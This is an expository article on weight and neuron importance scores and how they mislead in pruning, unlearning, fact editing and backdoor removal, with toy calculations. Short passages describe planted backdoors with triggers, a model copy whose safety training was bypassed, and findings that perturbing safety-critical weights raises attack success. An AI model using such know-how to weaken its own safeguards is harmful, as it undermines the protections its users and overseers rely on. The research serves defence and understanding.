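# Parameter importance scores in pruning, unlearning, editing and backdoor removal, and where they mislead

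## What an importance score is and the jobs it is given

An importance score is a number that estimates how much a chosen behaviour of a neural network depends on one of the network's weights or neurons. Researchers use these scores to decide which weights in a trained network to delete so that it fits on a phone, for example, or which to change so that it stops reproducing someone's private data. The idea goes back to work on shrinking networks in the late 1980s. Researchers now also use the same few scores, with small changes, to correct facts, remove planted behaviours, reduce harmful answers and make models forget training data.

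A network depends far more on some weights than on others, so ranking them is useful. Datta, Liu and Chhabra (2026), in *Weight-Adjusted Gradients Reveal Parameter Importance and Failure Modes in LLMs*, used an importance score to pick about 1,500 of a language model's three billion weights. When they switched those off, the model's accuracy fell to nearly zero on most of their tests. Localization is the further claim that a behaviour or a piece of knowledge depends on an identified part of the network, such as the weights with the highest scores. Scores provide evidence for localization, but the quality of that evidence ranges from good to very poor.

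### The parts of a network

A neural network turns an input into an output through a long series of multiplications and additions. The weights are the numbers it multiplies by. Training sets the weights, which then stay the same for every input. A neuron adds up its weighted inputs and passes on a single number, its activation, which changes with the input. In a transformer, the design behind current language models, each neuron has one set of weights for its inputs and another for its output. Transformers also contain attention heads, larger units that carry information from earlier words to the current one. One fairly small reasoning model, with 1.5 billion weights, has 336 attention heads and about 251,000 neurons.

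The loss measures how badly the network did on an example. For a language model, it is high when the model gave a low probability to the words that came next. The gradient has one entry per weight, and each entry is the rate at which the loss would change if that weight alone moved slightly. Training repeatedly computes the gradient and moves the weights a small step in the direction that lowers the loss.

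The direct way to find out whether a component matters is to ablate it, which means switching it off or replacing its output, then running the network again to see what changes. *Locate, Steer, and Improve* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of methods for finding and changing the parts behind a behaviour, points out that the compute this takes grows in proportion to the number of components. Ablating a billion weights one at a time is therefore impractical, whereas one forward and one backward pass give a gradient for every weight. An importance score is usually a faster substitute for ablation, built from weight size, gradients, activations or some product of them.

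Substitutes can be wrong, and Zhang and colleagues give two ways this happens with scores based on activations. A neuron may be strongly active but make no difference because a later layer cancels its output. If the examples never bring out the behaviour, the neurons that matter for it have low activations and get low scores.

### Score, select, intervene

Nearly all the methods involve collecting examples of the behaviour, scoring every weight on them, selecting some of the weights, and changing those. *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism* (Orgad, Wei and colleagues, 2026) uses a version of this procedure that is easy to describe.

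1. They collected harmful requests together with harmful answers, which they got from a copy of the model whose safety training they had bypassed. They also collected ordinary requests and answers.
2. They scored every weight twice, once for its contribution to the harmful answers and once for its contribution to the ordinary ones.
3. They took the top-scoring fraction for harmful answers and struck out every weight that was also in the top fraction for ordinary answers. They tuned the two fractions on separate data, looking for low harmfulness and high general ability.
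4. They set the remaining weights to zero.

Step 3 produces a mask, which is the list of weights that the intervention may change. Here the mask contained only roughly 0.0005 to 0.001 percent of the model's weights, or 40,000 to 80,000 in a model with eight billion. Harmful answers dropped sharply under several kinds of attack, and the model kept most of its other abilities.

Zeroing is only one option for step 4. Some methods shrink the selected weights by a factor. The method in *Improved Localized Machine Unlearning Through the Lens of Memorization* (2024) resets the most critical weights and then retrains them. Others start from the selected weights' current values and train only those weights. Fact editors compute new values and write them in. These operations are quite different, so a mask that works for one may not work for another.

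Step 1 deserves more suspicion than it usually gets, because the examples define what "the behaviour" is. Mishra (2026), in *The Fragility of Reasoning-Importance Attribution for Pruning Language Models*, scored attention heads in models that write out their reasoning before answering a maths problem. Scoring the heads on the final answer seems natural. But the model has already stated the answer at the end of its reasoning, so repeating it is trivial, and a score computed on those words contains almost no signal. In two models of 1.5 billion weights, deleting heads by that score left accuracy 28 and 32 percentage points lower than deleting the same number by a score computed on the reasoning itself. (Results for two larger models were too noisy to settle the matter there.)

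### The jobs

Pruning removes weights, neurons or attention heads so that a model needs less memory and computation, ideally without a noticeable change in its behavior. Mixed-precision quantization, a related method, keeps every weight but stores most of them at lower precision. Datta and colleagues used their score to choose the 5 or 10 percent of weight groups to keep at higher precision.

Unlearning is meant to undo the influence of particular training data, often because somebody has a legal right to have it deleted. The training data is divided into a forget set, which contains the examples to remove, and a retain set, which contains the examples to keep. Retraining from scratch on only the retain set would remove that influence, but this usually takes too much compute for a large model, so most methods adjust the existing model.

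Fact editing aims to replace one piece of knowledge in a model, such as the name of an office holder, without changing unrelated knowledge. The usual approach, "locate then edit", uses a score or a series of ablations to choose a layer, then a formula to rewrite weights in that layer. Editing the wrong layer can leave the old fact in place or disturb unrelated knowledge.

A backdoor is a behaviour that an attacker has planted in a model along with a trigger, an input pattern that sets it off. In a language model the trigger can be a memorized string, as *Mitigating Memorization in Language Models* notes. Defenders who remove backdoors by pruning look for the neurons that respond to the trigger or carry its effect, and cut them, hoping that the trigger will no longer set off the behaviour.

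### The same ranking from opposite ends

Importance scores are used both to compress a model, by discarding the lowest-ranked weights, and to remove a behaviour, by targeting the highest-ranked ones. Hatefi, Dreyer and colleagues (2025), in *Attribution-guided Pruning for Compression, Circuit Discovery, and Targeted Correction in LLMs*, used one score for both. To compress the model, they computed the score on general text and deleted the least relevant weights. To correct toxic output, they computed it on toxic examples and on general text, took the difference, and deleted the weights that mattered much more for the toxic examples.

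The second use reverses the sign, but it also requires much more of the score. Compression only requires that the lowest-scoring weights really are dispensable, and large networks tend to have plenty of those. Errors in the ordering near the top don't matter, because those weights are left alone. Removal depends entirely on the highest-scoring weights, and a weight can score highly for the wrong reason. For example, many of the weights that matter most for toxic sentences matter for sentences in general. This is the reason for the subtraction in Hatefi and colleagues, the striking-out step in Orgad and colleagues, and the score in *PruneForget* (2026), which prunes and unlearns an image model in one go by measuring the importance of the forget set relative to the retain set.

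A score's success in compression is therefore weak evidence that it will work in the other role. *Module-Aware Parameter-Efficient Machine Unlearning on Transformers* (2025) reports a small test of this. Its method selects attention heads and groups of neurons for unlearning. The researchers tried narrowing that selection to the top tenth of weights as ranked by Wanda, a popular compression score, computed on the forget set, but this did not improve unlearning.

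### Four claims a score may have to support

People who say that an intervention "found the weights responsible" may mean several things at once. Four of these meanings recur in this subject, and an everyday example helps to tell them apart.

Suppose we want a model to lose one behavior, and we use an importance score to choose which parameters to remove. The choice has *necessity* if the behavior disappears when those parameters are removed, and *specificity* if the model's other behaviors remain. It has *uniqueness* if no other set of parameters would have worked as well, and *stability* if computing the score on a different sample of data would have led to the same choice.

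Any one of these can hold alone:

- **Necessity.** The owner sends home the person who turns on the gas. There is no soup, but there is no dinner either. Sending home the person with the door keys would have done just as well, and on another evening the owner might have noticed the keys first.
- **Specificity.** The owner sends home a trainee who happened to be standing by the pot. Everything else on the menu arrives, and so does the soup. Any trainee would have done, and tomorrow a different one will be standing there.
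- **Stability.** The head waiter carries the soup out every night, so any set of evenings leads to the head waiter. Another waiter takes over the soup and the wine goes unpoured, as it would with any waiter missing.
- **Uniqueness.** This takes a different restaurant, where everybody has keys and can light the stove. The fish cook makes most of the soup and all of the grilled fish. Without the fish cook fewer bowls come out and the grill stays cold, while nobody else's absence would reduce the soup at all. But the fish cook often works out of sight, and on those evenings the owner would have picked someone else.

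In networks, too, one of these claims can hold without the others. Ablation most directly tests necessity, though the result depends on what the experimenter puts in place of the missing part. Yavuz (2026), in *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?*, set twelve selected neurons to zero in a small language model that was answering questions about capital cities. The model's preference for the right answer fell by 27 percent, while zeroing twelve random neurons had no effect. When Yavuz instead gave the selected neurons the values they take on questions about other capitals, the preference barely changed. Their activations were nearly constant from question to question. The model depended on that steady signal, but there was no sign that the neurons held information about a particular capital, such as Paris.

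Showing that weights are necessary for a behaviour also doesn't show that they are sufficient to produce it by themselves. Orgad and colleagues state that keeping only the weights they identified and zeroing the rest makes the model collapse.

The evidence on specificity is mixed and seems to depend on the behaviour. Orgad and colleagues separated harmful answers fairly cleanly from the model's other abilities, although the pruned models followed instructions somewhat worse and refused more harmless questions about money. The same procedure could not separate factual knowledge. Mishra subtracted a non-reasoning baseline from each score to find components specific to mathematical reasoning, but this did not isolate them either. For attention heads, the resulting ranking differed from the plain one by about as much as it changed when recomputed on a different half of the data. For neurons,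 ablating the top 1 percent by the baseline-subtracted score harmed reasoning less than ablating the top 1 percent by the plain score.

Testing uniqueness requires a comparison with other sets of weights. The simplest is a random-mask control, which runs the same intervention on an equal number of randomly chosen weights. Habbati, Merlo and colleagues (2026), in *Gradient Concentration, Not Weight Saliency, Explains Representation-Level Class Unlearning*, ran this control for a well-known unlearning method that retrains only the weights with the largest gradients on the forget set. They applied the method to an image classifier, one class at a time, and measured how much of the class they could still recover from its internal activations. Using a random mask or no mask gave statistically equivalent results, but none of the three approaches erased much. On the simpler of the two image datasets,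 recovery stayed about 52 percentage points above that of a model retrained without the class.

A mask can also beat a random control without being unique, since another well-chosen set might do equally well. Yavuz looked for such sets inside groups of twelve neurons, using riddles that take two steps, such as going from *The Lion King* to Simba and then to the villain, Scar. Copying in the twelve activations from the simpler question about the film's main character usually switched the model's preference from Scar to Simba, and random neurons never did this. Yavuz then tried all 4,096 subsets of each group. Four neurons were enough for the *Lion King* riddle in one model. Across three models, between 3 in 10 and 7 in 8 of the riddles that the full group could switch could also be switched by either of two subsets with no neuron in common. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025) similarly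 found that several incompatible explanations passed the usual tests in networks small enough for researchers to list every candidate.

Stability is the easiest of the four to check, but people often skip it. One can split the examples in half, score the weights on each half and compare the rankings. Mishra did this and found agreement of 0.06 for single neurons and 0.78 for groups of a hundred neurons, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, studied circuits, which are sets of connected components that researchers credit with a behaviour. They redrew the examples at random a hundred times, repeated the whole search each time, and measured how many connections each pair of resulting circuits shared. The circuits varied a great deal. *Certified Circuits* (2026) reports that even replacing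 examples with others that mean the same can produce a substantially different circuit.

However, high agreement does not guarantee a good mask. In experiments by Habbati and colleagues, the masks for different forgotten classes overlapped heavily. A selection that hardly changes with the target is stable in a sense, but it is poor evidence that the selected weights are specifically related to that target.

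### Three ways to spread a behaviour over a network

Much of the trouble with importance scores comes from how networks arrange what they learn, and three arrangements are easy to confuse. In a distributed representation, many weights or neurons each contribute a little to a behaviour, so a mask that selects only a few of them captures only part of it. With redundancy, several components can each do the same job, so losing one changes little. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) describes backup attention heads that contribute more once researchers ablate the important ones. In superposition, a network represents more features than it has neurons by using overlapping directions in its activations. One neuron can then take part in several unrelated features, and removing it damages all of them.

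## How the scores are computed and what each one measures

A network with two weights is enough to show how the common scores differ. Suppose its two inputs are always 1, so its output is w₁ + w₂. The correct output is 2, and the loss is half the squared error, ½(w₁ + w₂ − 2)². Training has stopped at w₁ = w₂ = 1, where the loss is 0.

This network is small enough that we can calculate the effect of deleting a weight (setting it to zero) directly, without a score. Deleting w₁ lowers the output to 1 and raises the loss to 0.5. If w₂ can then adjust, it moves to 2 and the loss returns to 0. Deleting both weights lowers the output to 0 and raises the loss to 2. So there are at least two correct answers to how much w₁ matters, 0.5 and 0, and we can't tell from either that deleting both weights raises the loss to 2.

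### Weight size

The simplest score is the weight's magnitude |w|, its value with the sign dropped. It takes no data and no computation beyond sorting. In the example, both weights score 1.

A magnitude ranking is computed without data, so it is the same for every behaviour. You can't tell from a weight's size whether the weight matters for toxic sentences or for arithmetic.

Sun, Liu and colleagues (2023) point out in *A Simple and Effective Pruning Approach for Large Language Models* that magnitude also leaves out the inputs. A weight of 0.1 on an input of 100 contributes 10 to its neuron, while a weight of 1 on an input of 1 contributes only 1, yet magnitude pruning would delete the weight of 0.1. Large language models do have inputs this uneven. Sun and colleagues cite earlier work which found that, in models with roughly six billion weights or more, a few internal features are about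 100 times larger than typical ones.

Still, choosing weights by magnitude is far better than choosing them at random. In *Optimal Brain Damage*, one of the earliest pruning studies, Le Cun, Denker and Solla deleted weights from a network that read handwritten digits. Random deletion did so much damage that they couldn't plot it on the same scale as deletion by magnitude.

### Weight times gradient

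Most other scores start from a standard approximation, the Taylor series. If each weight wᵢ moves by an amount δᵢ, then

change in loss ≈ Σ gᵢδᵢ + ½ Σ Hᵢᵢδᵢ² + ½ Σ Hᵢⱼδᵢδⱼ (the last sum runs over pairs of different weights).

Here gᵢ is the gradient for weight i. Hᵢᵢ is the curvature, the rate at which that gradient changes as weight i moves. Hᵢⱼ is the rate at which the gradient for weight i changes as weight j moves, so the last sum contains the interactions between weights. The table of all H values is the Hessian. In the example, both gradients are 0 and all four entries of the Hessian are 1.

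Deleting a weight w changes it by −w. If we keep only the first-order term of the loss's Taylor expansion, the predicted change in loss is −w·g, where g is the gradient of the loss with respect to that weight. The size of this change, |w·g|, is the first-order score. *SNIP* (Lee, Ajanthan and Torr, 2018) derives it by putting an imaginary switch on every connection and calculating how the loss responds as the switch starts to turn off. *Pruning for Feature-Preserving Circuits in CNNs* (2022) shows algebraically that this response equals the weight times its gradient. Computing the score therefore takes about as much compute as an ordinary gradient.

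This score treats the loss as linear all the way from w to zero. In the example, both weights score 0, although deleting either one raises the loss by 0.5. Any well-trained network has this problem to some degree, because training pushes the average gradient towards zero. Lee and colleagues avoided it by scoring networks before training. People who look for a behaviour in a trained model instead compute gradients on a chosen set of examples, such as a forget set. Weights that minimize the loss over all the training data usually don't minimize it on that set.

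The straight-line estimate can be inaccurate even when the gradient isn't zero. Suppose w₁ is 1.1 instead of 1. The gradient is then 0.1, so the first-order prediction is that deleting w₁ lowers the loss by 0.11, but deleting it raises the loss by 0.495. The curvature term, ½ × 1 × 1.1² = 0.605, accounts for the whole difference.

Some versions keep the sign of w·g. Lee and colleagues dropped it, reasoning that a connection with a strong effect in either direction should stay so that training can adjust it. But the sign is useful for removing a behaviour. If the loss measures how well a model reproduces harmful answers, a weight that supports those answers and a weight that suppresses them can have the same |w·g|. Deleting the second would make the model more harmful.

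The score also depends on whether a program takes absolute values before or after averaging over examples. If w·g is 3 on half of the examples and −3 on the other half, averaging first gives a score of 0, while taking absolute values first gives 3. Two programs that both compute "the first-order score" can therefore rank weights quite differently.

Qi, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Identification and Intervention of Safety-Critical Parameters in Large Language Models*, interpret these scores as guesses about how far each weight will move. The plain gradient |g| suits an intervention that moves every weight by the same amount, and |w·g| suits one that moves each weight in proportion to its size. They instead multiplied the gradient by a standard deviation, which estimates how much a weight typically varies. They also replaced the usual loss with a second model's judgement of how safe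 the answers were. When they added random noise to the 1 percent of weights their score ranked highest in an eight-billion-weight version of Llama 3, the success rate of attacks rose from 15.3 to 59.1 percent. It was 37.6 percent with weights chosen by |w·g| and 15.6 percent with random ones. Since they changed both the multiplier and the loss, it is hard to tell how much the standard deviation contributed. The ranking might also be worse at choosing weights to zero, since this test only added noise.

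### Weight times curvature

Optimal Brain Damage, the method that Le Cun and colleagues proposed, uses the middle sum of the approximation. They made three simplifying assumptions:

1. Training has converged, so the gradients are zero and the first sum disappears.
2. The loss is close to quadratic, so nothing beyond the second derivatives matters.
3. Weights don't interact, so the cost of deleting several is the sum of the costs of deleting each one alone.

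What remains is a score of ½·Hᵢᵢ·w². In the example this is 0.5 for each weight, which is exactly the cost of deleting one.

The third assumption makes the method practical to compute. The network had about 2,600 parameters, so its full Hessian had more than six million entries. Computing only the diagonal entries takes about as much computation as an ordinary gradient.

The same assumption fails in the example. Adding the two scores gives a predicted loss increase of 1, but deleting both weights raises the loss by 2. The difference comes from the interaction term, which the sum leaves out. Each deletion lowers the output by 1, and an error of 2 produces four times the loss of an error of 1. The sum can also be too high. If the output were w₁ − w₂ and the correct output 0, deleting either weight alone would raise the loss by 0.5, but deleting both would leave it unchanged.

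Le Cun and colleagues saw the same failure in their digit network. The predicted loss agreed well with the measured loss until they had deleted about 800 parameters, or 30 percent, and then the two diverged. They attributed this partly to interactions between parameters and partly to the quadratic approximation being worse for the larger weights they were deleting by then. Interactions are a problem for masks in general, because a mask usually changes thousands of weights together while each score is computed for one weight alone.

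### Deleting a weight and adjusting the others

Hassibi and Stork's *Second order derivatives for network pruning* presents Optimal Brain Surgeon, which accounts for interactions between weights. Its score estimates how much the loss would rise if one weight were deleted and all the others were then adjusted to compensate as well as possible. The score is w²/(2[H⁻¹]ᵢᵢ), where H⁻¹ is the inverse of the full Hessian. The same calculation gives the adjustments, so the network doesn't need retraining after each deletion.

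The two weights in the example are perfect substitutes, so the two rows of the Hessian are identical and it has no inverse. Hassibi and Stork get around this by adding a small number α, between 10⁻⁸ and 10⁻⁴, to the diagonal. With α = 10⁻⁴, each weight scores about 0.0001, and the compensating change moves the surviving weight from 1 to 1.9999. The score is nearly 0, as it should be when the other weight is allowed to adjust.

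Only one of the two weights can be deleted, even though both score 0. Once w₁ is deleted and w₂ has moved to 2, the score for w₂ rises to 2. Hassibi and Stork therefore recompute the scores after every deletion. A weight with a low score can also contribute to the output, as in this example, where each weight supplies half of it.

Hassibi and Stork tested Optimal Brain Surgeon on a network with nine weights that computes "exclusive or", which is true when exactly one of two inputs is true. Magnitude, Optimal Brain Damage and Optimal Brain Surgeon each picked a different weight to delete. Only the network pruned with Optimal Brain Surgeon could do the task, and retraining did not fix the other two. Every Hessian they examined (the matrix of the loss's second derivatives) had large entries off the diagonal, which represent interactions between weights. In their analysis, pruning by magnitude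 assumes that the loss curves equally for every weight and that weights don't interact, while Optimal Brain Damage assumes only that weights don't interact.

However, computing the inverse takes time proportional to the number of training examples times the square of the number of weights. For a model with a billion weights, the matrix would have 10¹⁸ entries. SparseGPT, a pruning method for language models, therefore applies the idea to one layer at a time and tries to preserve that layer's output.

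### The diagonal Fisher

The Fisher score became popular through work on the opposite of deletion. Kirkpatrick, Pascanu and colleagues (2016), in *Overcoming catastrophic forgetting in neural networks*, wanted to train a network on a new task without losing the old one. Their method, elastic weight consolidation, adds a penalty to the new task's loss:

(λ/2) Σ Fᵢ(wᵢ − wᵢ\*)²

Here wᵢ\* is the weight's value after the old task, λ sets the strength of the penalty, and Fᵢ is the diagonal Fisher. The penalty pulls each weight back toward its old value, more strongly for the weights that mattered more to the old task.

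To compute Fᵢ, we give the model an input and draw an output at random from its predicted probabilities. We then take the gradient of that output's log-probability with respect to wᵢ, square it, and average over many inputs and draws. Fᵢ measures how much the model's predictions change when wᵢ moves slightly. To get a deletion score from it, we set wᵢ to zero in the penalty. With λ = 1, this gives ½·Fᵢ·w², which is the Optimal Brain Damage score with the Fisher in place of the curvature.

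In the example, using half the squared error as the loss corresponds to a model that predicts a bell curve with variance 1, centred on its output. The squared distance between a number drawn from that curve and the centre is 1 on average. The gradient for each weight has the same size as the distance, so its average square, the Fisher, is 1 for both weights, the same as the curvature.

The Fisher and the Hessian can differ even at a minimum of the loss, although Kirkpatrick and colleagues describe the Fisher as equivalent to the second derivative of the loss near one. So do Foster, Schoepf and Brintrup (2023) in *Fast Machine Unlearning Without Retraining Through Selective Synaptic Dampening*, whose unlearning method shrinks weights with a much higher Fisher on the forget set than on the training data as a whole. Kunstner, Balles and Hennig (2019) give more careful conditions in *Limitations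 of the Empirical Fisher Approximation for Natural Gradient Descent*. For squared error and the usual classification loss, the Hessian equals the full Fisher matrix plus a term that multiplies the model's prediction errors by the curvature of its raw outputs. This term is zero if the model fits every example perfectly, or if its outputs are linear in the weights, as in the example. It also averages out to close to zero if the model's probabilities match the true ones and there is plenty of data.

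Even a correct Fisher matrix loses a lot of information when we keep only its diagonal. In one test, *Continual Learning through Control Minimization* (2026) measured an overlap of about 0.09 between the diagonal and the full matrix, on a scale where 1 means they are proportional. A matrix that treats all weights alike scored 0.01. Even in the two-weight example, where the overlap is 0.71, the diagonal misses half of the effect of deleting both weights.

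### Labels from the model and labels from the data

A lot of code uses the training labels instead of drawing outputs from the model. The result is called the empirical Fisher, though Kunstner and colleagues show that it isn't an estimate of the Fisher. In the example, the training label and the output are both 2, so the gradient is 0 and the empirical Fisher is 0 for both weights. The true Fisher is still 1. Whenever a model of this kind fits all its data perfectly, the empirical Fisher is 0 for every weight, however much the model depends on that weight.

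Now suppose half of the training labels are 2 + d and the other half are 2 − d. The best output is still 2, and both the curvature and the true Fisher are still 1. The empirical Fisher is d², so it is 0.01 if d is 0.1, and 100 if d is 10. It measures how widely the labels scatter around the predictions. It agrees with the curvature only when d is 1, because the labels then have the same variance as the model's predicted distribution. *New insights and perspectives on the natural gradient method* (2014) had already warned that the empirical Fisher is much less useful than the true one as a measure of curvature.

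In classification, the empirical and true Fisher both shrink as the model becomes confident in the correct class, but the empirical Fisher shrinks faster. If the model gives the correct class probability p, then for the raw output of that class the empirical Fisher is (1 − p)² and the true Fisher is p(1 − p). Both are 0.25 at p = 0.5, but at p = 0.99 the empirical Fisher is 0.0001 and the true Fisher is 0.0099. The uncertain example therefore counts 2,500 times as much as the confident one in the empirical Fisher, but only about 25 times as much in the true Fisher. As a result, a ranking by empirical Fisher mostly reflects the examples on which the model is unsure or wrong. This is a problem for unlearning, because a forget set consists of training examples, which models tend to fit well.

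Liu and Chang (2026), in *Elastic Weight Consolidation Done Right for Continual Learning*, argue that this shrinkage leaves important weights unprotected. They reverse the sign of the network's raw outputs when computing the scores, so that confident correct predictions produce large gradients. They report that this change clearly outperforms the standard method.

The training labels account for only part of the problem. When a model is very confident, the loss is almost flat, so a small change to a weight barely affects it, but deleting the weight can still raise it greatly. For example, suppose a two-class model has one weight of 10 and an input of 1, which gives the correct class a probability p of 0.99995. The Optimal Brain Damage score predicts that deleting the weight raises the loss by about 0.002. Deleting it actually gives each class a probability of 0.5 and raises the loss to 0.69,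 around 300 times the predicted increase. With two classes, Liu and Chang's reversed score for the correct output is p², which is close to 1 here. This score is no longer an estimate of curvature, and it may work better partly for that reason.

*On the Computation of the Fisher Information in Continual Learning* (van de Ven, 2025) compares several ways of computing the Fisher for elastic weight consolidation, using a network trained on five image tasks in a row. The penalty raised final accuracy from 69.5 percent to 84.9 percent when the computation covered every possible label, 83.8 percent with labels drawn from the model, and 83.3 percent with training labels. Each of the three accuracies with the penalty has a standard error of about 0.7 points, so the evidence that the choice of labels affects accuracy is only suggestive. On an easier set of tasks, all versions reached about 99 percent,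 but the best value of λ differed between them by orders of magnitude.

Tuning λ can make up for a score that is too small overall, but it can't correct the order of the weights, which decides a top-1-percent mask. Van de Ven compared accuracies, not rankings. There is little reason to accept the empirical version, because drawing one label per example from the model takes no more compute than using the training label, as Kunstner and colleagues note. Van de Ven's running times for the two were the same. Some recent work draws labels from the model, including *Do Artificial Neural Networks Need Dendritic Nanotubes?* (2026).

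As a further shortcut, many programs square the combined gradient of a batch of examples, instead of squaring each example's gradient before combining them. Van de Ven thinks this is probably the most widely used version in continual learning, because two popular libraries include it. Opposite gradients cancel within a batch, so the score depends on how the data is shuffled. With labels of 2 + d and 2 − d, a batch containing one of each gives a score of 0, while a batch of two identical labels doesn't.

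Lanyon, Finke and colleagues (2025), in *On the Importance of Multiple Training Seeds for Evaluating Machine Unlearning*, found this shortcut in the published code for Foster and colleagues' method. Correcting it made repeated runs on the same model give the same result. But they kept the old settings, and the standard deviation of accuracy on a forgotten class across separately trained models rose from less than one percentage point to roughly 21. Settings tuned for one version of "the Fisher" may not work for another.

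### Scores from activations

Sun and colleagues' score, Wanda, multiplies a weight's magnitude by the size of its input. For the weight from input j to neuron i, the score is |Wᵢⱼ|·‖Xⱼ‖, where ‖Xⱼ‖ is the square root of the sum of the squared values of input j over all the words in some sample text. They used 128 passages. Wanda needs one forward pass and no gradients, and computing it can be 300 times faster than computing SparseGPT's score.

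With a single example, both weights in the two-weight network get a Wanda score of 1. Squaring a weight's score gives the squared change in the neuron's output when that weight alone is deleted. Sun and colleagues show that Wanda is essentially Optimal Brain Damage applied to one layer, with that layer's output in place of the loss, so it also ignores interactions between weights. Deleting both weights gives a squared change in the output of 4, while their squared scores add up to only 2.

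Wanda also leaves out everything that happens after the layer, so a change in the layer's output counts the same whether it has no effect on the model's answer or makes it wrong. *Wanda++* (2025) describes variants that add gradients to the score to capture some of these later effects.

Wanda compares each weight only with the other weights that enter the same neuron, and deletes the same share of weights from every neuron. Sun and colleagues found that this worked better for language models than comparing weights across a whole layer, though not for image classifiers. Those results don't support using Wanda for localization by ranking all of a model's scores in one list and taking the highest.

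Mean activation is a neuron's average output over a chosen set of examples, and computing it takes one forward pass. In the two-weight network, each input has a mean activation of 1. The first input's score would still be 1 if w₁ were 0 and that input had no effect, because the score doesn't include the weights that carry the activation onward. Averaging also hides variation. A neuron that alternates between 5 and −5 scores 0, while one that is stuck at 5 scores 5, even though it carries no information about which example the model is processing. A constant neuron can still be important, though, as Yavuz's capital-city experiment showed with nearly constant neurons.

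### Rescaling a network without changing it

Many networks use ReLU neurons, which pass on a positive total unchanged and replace a negative one with zero. Multiplying all of such a neuron's incoming weights by 10, along with any constant it adds, makes its output ten times larger. Dividing its outgoing weights by 10 then leaves the next layer's input unchanged. The network still computes the same function, so a claim about which weights a behaviour depends on should still hold after the change.

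If a neuron has an input of 1, one incoming weight of 1 and one outgoing weight of 1, the two weights have equal magnitudes and equal Fisher scores. Rescaling the incoming weight to 10 and the outgoing weight to 0.1 makes the incoming weight 100 times as important by magnitude. But the Fisher scores become 0.01 for the incoming weight and 100 for the outgoing one, which makes the outgoing weight 10,000 times as important by that measure.

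Multiplying a weight by 10 divides its gradient by 10, so the first-order score w·g stays the same. The Optimal Brain Damage score doesn't change either, because the curvature falls by a factor of 100 while w² rises by the same factor. Lee and colleagues criticize both magnitude and Hessian scores for depending on the scale of the weights, but for this kind of rescaling the criticism applies only to magnitude. Optimal Brain Surgeon is also unaffected, apart from the small α. Wanda scores for the incoming weights all rise tenfold, so their order within the neuron doesn't change. The neuron's mean activation also rises tenfold.

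Language models that don't use ReLU also have weights that can be rescaled without changing the output. In a standard attention head, only a weighted average separates the value weights from the output weights, so scaling one set up and the other down by the same factor leaves the head's output unchanged. Training doesn't set these scales at random, which may help explain why magnitude works as well as it does as an importance score.

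The Fisher's sensitivity to scale is appropriate when an intervention will move weights by similar absolute amounts, because a move of 0.05 changes a weight of 0.1 by half but a weight of 10 by only 0.5%. If the intervention will set weights to zero, the score has to include their size.

### Matching the score to the intervention

| Score | What it requires | Value for each weight in the example | Question it answers |
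|---|---|---|---|
| Weight times gradient | One forward and one backward pass | 0 | **Small nudge:** how would the loss change if the weight moved slightly, in proportion to its size? |
| True diagonal Fisher | Gradients for single examples, with labels drawn from the model | 1 | **Small nudge:** how much would the predictions change if the weight moved by a small fixed amount? |
| Magnitude | The weights only | 1 | **Deletion alone:** which weight costs least to delete, if all have equal curvature and don't interact? |
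| Optimal Brain Damage | Diagonal second derivatives | 0.5 | **Deletion alone:** how much would the loss rise if nothing else changed? |
| Wanda | The weights and one forward pass | 1 | **Deletion alone:** how much would this layer's output change? |
| Optimal Brain Surgeon | The inverse of the full Hessian | About 0 | **Deletion with adjustment:** how much would the loss rise after the other weights compensated? |
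| Empirical diagonal Fisher | Gradients for single examples, with training labels | 0 | **None of these:** how strongly do individual training examples still pull on the weight? |
| Mean activation | One forward pass | 1 (for each input) | **None of these:** how active is the neuron on these examples? |

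## Redundant and compensating components

Suppose a network's output is min(1, a + b), where the two components a and b both equal 1. The output is 1, and it stays at 1 if we set either component to zero. If we set both to zero, it drops to 0. At least one component is necessary for the behaviour, but if we ablate them one at a time, we measure an effect of zero for each.

Gradients don't help here because the output is 1 for any sum above 1. A small change to either part has no effect, so the gradient and curvature are both zero. In the earlier two-weight network, by contrast, deleting one weight raised the loss. Scores for a network's inputs have the same problem. *Learning Important Features Through Propagating Activation Differences* (2017) avoids it by comparing the output with its value at a chosen reference point. If the reference is zero for both parts, the output differs from its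 reference value by 1, and a and b each get half the credit because they are interchangeable.

Suppose a third part, c, also equals 1 but has no connection to the output. Its activation, gradient and ablation effect are the same as b's, so no score built from those three measurements can distinguish b from c. Yet once a is removed, the output depends entirely on b. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (Gong, Lu and colleagues, 2026) proves more generally that a perfect backup can be indistinguishable from an irrelevant component until someone removes the component it backs up.

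### Removing parts together

The obvious remedy is joint ablation, removing several components at once. Removing a and b together lowers the output by 1, while their separate effects add up to 0. This difference of 1 is the interaction between a and b.

Testing components together is difficult because there are so many combinations. In the small reasoning model mentioned at the start, the 336 attention heads form 56,280 pairs, and the neurons form more than 31 billion. Testing pairs may also miss redundancy among three or more components. If the output were min(1, a + b + c), with a, b and c each equal to 1, removing any two would change nothing. Testing every subset of n components takes 2ⁿ runs.

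Searching for the backups of a known component takes much less compute. Gong and colleagues' method ablates each candidate twice, once in the intact model and once after removing a chosen "primary" set, and ranks the candidates by how much their effect grows. In the example with c unconnected, removing a raises b's effect from 0 to 1 and leaves c's at 0. The method takes two runs per candidate plus two shared runs, but the user must supply the primary set.

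Shapley values don't require a primary set. To compute them, we remove the parts one at a time in every possible order, record how much the output drops each time, and average the drops for each part. If a is removed before b, the output drops by 0 when a is removed and by 1 when b is removed. If b is removed before a, the drops are swapped. So a and b each get ½, c gets 0, and the values add up to the total effect.

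Exact Shapley values are infeasible to compute for a real network. *Neuron Shapley* (Ghorbani and Zou, 2020) estimates them by sampling, with an algorithm that quickly finds the neurons with the largest values. Removing the 30 highest-scoring filters (groups of weights that each detect one pattern anywhere in an image) destroyed the accuracy of the image classifier Inception-v3. Defenders have also used Shapley values to choose which neurons to prune from backdoored models.

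A Shapley value doesn't predict the effect of a single deletion, though. If the output were (a + b)/2, each part would again get ½, but deleting one would halve the output instead of leaving it unchanged.

### Backup heads and the Hydra effect

Researchers first noticed this kind of redundancy in language models while studying a small grammatical task. The model gets a sentence about Mary and John going shopping that stops after "John gave a drink to", and it should continue with "Mary". In GPT-2 small, which has 144 attention heads, three "name mover" heads help write the correct name to the output. One measure of success is how far the logit for "Mary" exceeds the logit for "John". Logits are the raw scores that the model converts into probabilities.

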